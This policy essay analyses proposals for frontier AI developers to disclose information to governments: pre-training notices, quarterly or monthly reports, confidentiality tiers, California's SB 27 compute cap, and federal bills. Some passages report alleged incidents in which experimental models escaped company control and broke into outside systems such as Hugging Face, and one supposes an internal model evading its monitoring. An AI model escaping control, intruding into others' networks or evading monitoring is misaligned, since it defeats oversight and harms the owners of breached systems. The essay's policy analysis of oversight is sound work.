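At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess their models' risks before and during training. They also promised to be open about how they did this, and to tell their home governments what they could not safely publish. The promises were voluntary and did not specify exactly what to share. Belfield proposes eight items. The table gives a use for each and the main objection he expects.

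| Information before training | What officials could do with it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates | Schedule testers and cybersecurity support | Rivals could time their own releases to compete |
| Expected compute | See whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Reveals likely performance and costs |
| Description of the pretraining data, such as the share of biological sequences | Anticipate particular skills and risks | Rivals could copy the selection, and copyright holders could use it in court |
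| Expected capability and risk level | Prepare for a more dangerous model | Reveals likely performance |
| Plans for monitoring the model during training | Judge whether the company is ready for surprises | Could expose weaknesses to attackers |
| Location, owner, power source and capacity of the computing cluster | Confirm that they know of every large run in the country | Identifies a target and reveals costs |
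| Physical, staff and computer security | See where a company needs help | Could expose weaknesses to attackers |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | Judge whether the tests will be thorough | Very little, since companies name their testers afterwards anyway |

The EU's notification rule can apply before training starts, but of these eight items it requires only the compute estimate.

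Early notice would help most with scheduling. The UK AI Security Institute had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, ending four days before the model's release. Notice would help less with building new tests, because the institute spent five months on its Zero Energy network. Training Llama 3.1 405B would have taken about 78 days with all of Meta's chips running continuously, so notice on the first day would have given testers about half of the five months needed for a test like that. The US Commerce Department's abandoned 2024 proposal would have given them more time, since it covered runs that a company planned to start within six months.

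Belfield also wants police forces, schools and job-retraining services to have time to prepare. He worries that governments may overreact if they first hear of a powerful model from a company's blog post. But a FLOP count would not help a school prepare. Schools and employers would need the capability forecast, which is the least reliable item on the list.

The forecast also helps hold the developer to account afterwards. One complaint about Anthropic's biology rating for Claude Mythos 5.2 was that outsiders did not know what test result would have changed the company's decision. If a developer had to file its forecast and its cut-off before training, it could not quietly adjust either to suit the results. Officials could also check whether the testers the developer named had received the time and resources it promised.

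However, a company that expects extra scrutiny for a high forecast has a reason to file a low one, and a company that fears a penalty for a wrong forecast will keep it vague. Officials could reduce both problems by treating a wrong forecast as a reason to ask questions rather than an offence.

### Why release day is a poor deadline

Legislators can most easily require more disclosure at release, because developers already run tests and write a system card then. But companies are usually in a great hurry just before a release. If the law requires another document before the model can be released, managers will press safety staff to finish it on time, even if its quality suffers. Those staff may also have to drop more useful work.

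A model can also become dangerous before release. Someone can steal an unreleased model, and employees can give it access to code, computers and other AI systems. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had failed to secure and monitor tests of its models that summer. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Bonta said that experimental versions had escaped the company's control and broken into Hugging Face and other systems. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents in which it had lost control of models or they had gained access to outside networks. If reporting were required only from release, developers would not have had to tell officials about an experimental version before it caused trouble.

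A rule about releases may even make matters worse. It implies that a model is safe as long as the company keeps it in-house. It also makes releasing a model more burdensome than keeping it, so a company might use its best model privately for longer. Outsiders would then know less about how far the technology had advanced.

Alternatively, a company could report regularly, for example every quarter, on all the models it has. If its staff start using a new model on 10 January 2027 and the company releases it on 20 May, the report for the first quarter would cover the model's internal use before release.

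| Rule | Date of the report | Internal use before the report |
|---|---|---|
| Report when internal use begins | 10 January | None |
| Monthly report covering unreleased models | 31 January | 21 days |
| Quarterly report covering unreleased models | 31 March | 80 days |
| Report at release | 20 May | 130 days |
| Report within a month of release | 20 June | Up to 161 days |
| Quarterly report covering released models only | 30 June | 171 days |

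The quarterly report can come seven weeks before the release-day report if the law covers unreleased models, or six weeks after it if the law does not. If a legislature changed only the deadline, the reports would improve because staff would have more time to write them, but officials would learn about new models later than they do now.

A law could require reports on only those internal models that are clearly more capable than anything the company has released and that staff have used for longer than a set period. It could also exempt models below a certain level of ability and let companies wait a few months before publishing. The case for such a rule would be strongest if a company's internal models were far ahead of its public ones, say by more than a year's progress at the 2025 rate, or if its engineers mostly managed teams of AI agents.

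*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would have companies tell the U.S. government how they use AI to develop new models. This information would be awkward to include in a system card for a released model because it concerns how the company works.

### Why not start the duty at internal deployment

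If the danger begins with internal use, requiring the report before anyone in the company uses the model would close the gap completely. But it would make the rush to finish the report worse, since staff couldn't start work with the model until it was done. It would also be hard to tell when the duty applies. Developers save many versions of a model during training, test some of them, merge others and keep training the result, so "first internal use" could mean any of dozens of events.

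Companies would also fight such a rule harder, because it would force them to describe unannounced products when foreign rivals might not have to. A narrower rule that covered only internal models well ahead of the public ones would probably meet less resistance.

If a company reports on a regular schedule, it will sometimes use a new model before reporting on it. Officials then have to treat the results for an earlier model as evidence about the new one. That is reasonable if models improve gradually and safeguards are strong enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next several months, ideally six.

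Faster research would use up that margin. METR estimated that AI had made research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly 3 times. If capabilities sped up by the same factor, three months would bring nearly six months of progress at the earlier pace, or nine months using the higher estimate. A quarterly report could then be out of date before the next one was due. This is a good reason to prefer monthly reports for the few companies where AI already does much of the research, even though frequent reports are more likely to be rushed.

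### The burden on large and small developers

Belfield thinks reporting would take little work. Developers spend a long time planning a frontier training run, so they already know when and where they will train the model and how much compute they will use. Writing this down would cost a small fraction of what the run costs. This reply is convincing for facts that a company needs for its own planning, but weaker for anything it would have to create specially, such as a regular staff survey or a compute total recalculated under each jurisdiction's rules.

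In *AI Model Facts*, Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, argues that the expense of disclosure comes from avoiding mistakes, because the law punishes inaccurate or incomplete disclosures. A large company has lawyers and a policy team to check every statement, but a startup may not have a single lawyer. If each US state required different disclosures, the startup would have to keep up with all the rules, and large companies would gain an advantage.

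His alternative is a short fact sheet that the developer of a base model would publish with each release. It would list:

- the date at which the model's knowledge ends
- the release date
- the supported languages
- the location of the company's headquarters
- links to the terms of service
- possibly, scores on well-established benchmarks

Companies that fine-tune someone else's model would not have to publish a report, since they often don't know how the original developer trained it. Publishing anything beyond the report, including safety policies, would remain voluntary.

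This sheet could help a customer choose between two chatbots, but it could not help an official prepare for a dangerous model, because it omits compute, data sources and safety tests and appears only at release. Perault is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies, though Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in light rules for the companies it funds.

His objection applies much more to some laws than to others. California and New York reserve most of their duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue, while the EU's notification rule has no revenue limit. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $14 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for similar chips. A well-funded startup could afford that. It would then have to send the Commission a compute estimate and an explanation, which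 is little work, but it would also take on the far more demanding continuing duties for models with systemic risk. Legislators could protect such companies by exempting them from those continuing duties while still requiring the notification.

Perault's constitutional objection is more serious for early reports in the United States. Courts there generally allow the government to require commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. He cites two cases in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked state disclosure rules. The rules in *NetChoice v. Bonta* would have required companies to assess possible harm to children in writing. Those in *X Corp. v. Bonta* would have required social media companies to report on their content moderation. The court held that this would force them to express views on disputed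 subjects. Perault concludes that a law requiring developers to speculate about future risks would fail too.

If he is right, a requirement to report the expected risk level on Belfield's list would be harder to defend in court than one to report training dates, compute or a cluster's location, because the risk level is a judgement rather than a plain fact. It is also one of the items officials would most like to have. Letting developers report it in confidence may not help, because in *NetChoice* the court held that the First Amendment also limits mandatory disclosures made only to the government. A district judge has so far been more favourable to the state in the dispute over California's training-data law, but that law requires descriptions of datasets, not predictions.

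### Secrets and training sites

Belfield accepts that early reports would contain commercially sensitive information. A rival that knew when a run would end could bring forward its own release, and one that knew how much compute the run used could estimate the model's performance and cost. For most of the eight items, he concludes only that someone has to weigh this harm against the public benefit. He says companies that exchanged such details privately could break competition law, but he sees no such problem if they tell the public or a government.

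Much of this information becomes less valuable to rivals over time. The planned end date of a training run, for example, matters to them until the run ends, but hardly at all once the model is on sale. A law could require the developer to file a confidential report before training and publish most of it a few months after release. The public could then compare the developer's forecast with the results, though it would see the forecast too late to prepare for the model. Delaying publication would not protect the choice of training data, which a rival could still copy years later.

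Publishing the location of a training site could help a spy or saboteur. Belfield replies that the largest sites are hard to hide, because satellite images show their power plants and grid connections. He also argues that a cluster drawing a gigawatt makes economic sense only for frontier training, so anyone who finds one can guess its purpose. That argument looks weaker now that companies also need huge amounts of compute to serve users and run AI agents. In any case, an attacker gains less from knowing that a company trains models somewhere in Nebraska than from knowing which building will hold an unreleased model in March.

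Belfield proposes that a company share the details of its security only with its government, such as which of five levels it has reached on a scale from the research organisation RAND. The top level requires much tighter control over staff, hardware and software than AI companies are used to, so a government might also learn from the report where a company needs help.

### What the public loses when only regulators see a report

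Under tiered disclosure, regulators see more than the public does. The EU takes this approach with its technical file, and California does so with the summaries of internal-use risk that SB 53 requires. According to the bill summary published by CalMatters, these summaries, incident reports and reports from employees are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a public records request.

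Besides protecting secrets, confidentiality can make reports more informative. A company is more likely to describe a weakness frankly if its customers, rivals and attackers will not read about it. A regulator can also ask for more detail than any legislature would be willing to make public.

If reports are confidential, the public cannot check the regulator or the company. If a developer privately warned the state that an internal model had begun to evade its monitoring, and officials did nothing, nobody outside would know about the warning. Regulators also lose the help of outsiders, who far outnumber their own experts. AI researchers were able to object to a hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 within two days because Anthropic had described it in a public card. Anyone could test AI21's energy figures against its compute figures, but only while the company published both.

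Keeping compute reports confidential would also deprive researchers of data. The reports would not narrow the wide range of estimates of algorithmic progress unless officials were allowed to share the figures.

Publishing reports after a delay or publishing totals for the whole industry would restore some of this. A legislature could also require the regulator to publish how many reports it received, how many it checked and what it did about the problems it found. None of these measures would reveal a company's methods. A description of a current security weakness is the hardest information to share, and it should stay confidential until the company has fixed the weakness.

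### California's SB 27

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would make far more information public. State Senator Josh Becker introduced the bill in California on 7 December 2026, and Bonta is one of its sponsors. It mainly addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that developers would have to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide their computing resources, and that independent evaluators would verify the reports.

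The bill's duties would fall on any "very large frontier developer", according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Such a developer has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion in the past 12 months on frontier research and development, counting both compute and staff pay. Becker expects the definition to cover five companies, according to Focal News. The kind of startup Perault worries about would be exempt.

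The reports would cover what the company's frontier models can do, how it allocates its compute, and the results of staff surveys, including how much AI speeds up their work. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists the compute categories as risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers.

The EU collects a compute total for each model, which raises the question of which model an abandoned experiment belongs to. SB 27 would instead count every experiment towards the company's research share for that month, whether or not it led to a model. Officials would see research that a total for the final training run leaves out, but would not learn how much compute went into any one model.

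The bill also uses the figures to limit what companies do. From 1 April 2027, a covered developer could spend no more than a certain percentage of its compute on frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. It would also have to wait before using a new frontier model to automate its research. During the wait it could train the model further, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. The wait restarts whenever the model's parameters change, so a company that updated a model every week might never be able to use it to automate research. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank for now.

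From July 2027, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services could slow AI progress in other ways or set a minimum share of compute for safety. Focal News reports that the office would review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Data Governance Signal adds that the office would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options.

### Problems with the compute reports

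Lifland and colleagues support the bill because they want AI development to slow down, and they have advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors. This could have biased their estimate that the bill might, "quite optimistically", gain about a year. Their criticisms are more persuasive, since they have no reason to exaggerate the faults of a bill they want to pass.

For the first 18 months of the cap, the state would be enforcing it mainly on the basis of the companies' own figures. Independent verification would not begin until 1 October 2028, and until then the regulator would have no power to audit the figures itself. It would be hard for anyone else to check them, because satellite images, for example, cannot show how a company divides its computing capacity between research and customers.

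Even an honest report could mislead, because the bill counts operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. Suppose a company uses half of its H100 chips for research and half to serve customers. The research uses 16-bit numbers, while serving customers uses 8-bit numbers, which the same chip can process twice as fast. Research makes up a third of the total if the company counts each chip's maximum number of operations, but half if it counts chip-hours. If the cap were 40%, the company would comply by the first measure but not the second. Lifland and colleagues note that developers with more types of chip have more room for such choices, and consider this unfair to the others. The legislature could fix most of the problem by prescribing one method.

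Companies could also dispute how their work is categorized. For example, running agents to find flaws in a model's safeguards might count as risk mitigation or as research, and a developer near the cap would have an incentive to call it risk mitigation.

Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A company could automate its research with a new model just under that limit, which would not have to wait. They think algorithms improve fast enough for such a model to beat an older, larger one that had completed its waiting period. How serious this is depends on the rate of progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match one trained with 10^26 a year earlier. At MIRI's rate of 60 times a year, a new model could match one trained with ten times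 the compute about seven months earlier. After a waiting period of two or three months, the larger model would normally still be better. The exemption matters more if the period is long, or if companies can also escape the cap by using small models.

Large developers might also leave the research to startups, which could use the same models without a waiting period and without adding to the developer's total, and then get the results from them. Penalties might not deter the richest companies either. Each violation would carry a daily penalty of $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill has not yet set the percentage. Only the attorney general could sue.

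The last concern is timing. One of the project's forecasters gives a 50% chance that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap would start. That start date is already ambitious, because the legislature begins its main work on 4 January and would have less than three months to pass the bill.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses SB 27 but reports that Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, has mixed feelings about capping research at a fraction of a company's compute. Such a cap would let a company do more research by buying chips to serve customers. Under a 50% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 50,000 for research. If it bought another 100,000 to serve new customers, it could move 50,000 of its existing chips from customers to research without exceeding the cap. The cap would restrict companies with few customers the most.

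Mowshowitz is more confident about a companion bill, AB 1, which would strengthen SB 53. It would lower that law's compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, place outside evaluators in the companies, and add recursive self-improvement to the catastrophic risks they must address. If both bills passed, these evaluators might be able to examine the compute figures well before October 2028. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have welcomed the bills, but they were speaking for themselves.

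### Three federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious frontier AI bills in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Bill | Sponsors | Stage in early December 2026 | How developers would have to account for their models |
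|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Jay Obernolte (July version); Representative Lori Trahan (revised version) | July version introduced as H.R. 9925, since revised | In the July version, model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments, depending on the developer's size |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Introduced | Evaluation, and government approval before release |
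| SAFE AI Act | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Discussion draft | Evaluation by the new regulator |

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the duties in the July version of the FRONTIER Act. Most resemble duties in SB 53, and the main addition is independent audits. Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three bills.

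The MONITOR Act would change the purpose of documentation most, because a developer would need a licence to release an advanced model and would submit its test results as evidence for the application. Officials would be sure to see the results before release and could refuse permission if they were incomplete. But the developer would have far more to lose from an alarming result than it does when it publishes a system card, so the regulator would need to run or repeat the important tests itself. Licensing would also share the weakness described above, because it is triggered only by release. Without a separate duty, a company could use an unlicensed model internally for as long as it liked.

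The choice between these bills also affects California. The July version of the FRONTIER Act aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national standards. None of the three bills, as they stood in December, would override stronger state laws. But Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* describes another proposal, the Great American AI Act, which would override, for three years after it took effect, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It is still a discussion draft, but if Congress passed it in its current form in 2027, it could block SB 27's compute reports until 2030, well past the date when independent evaluators were due to start checking them.
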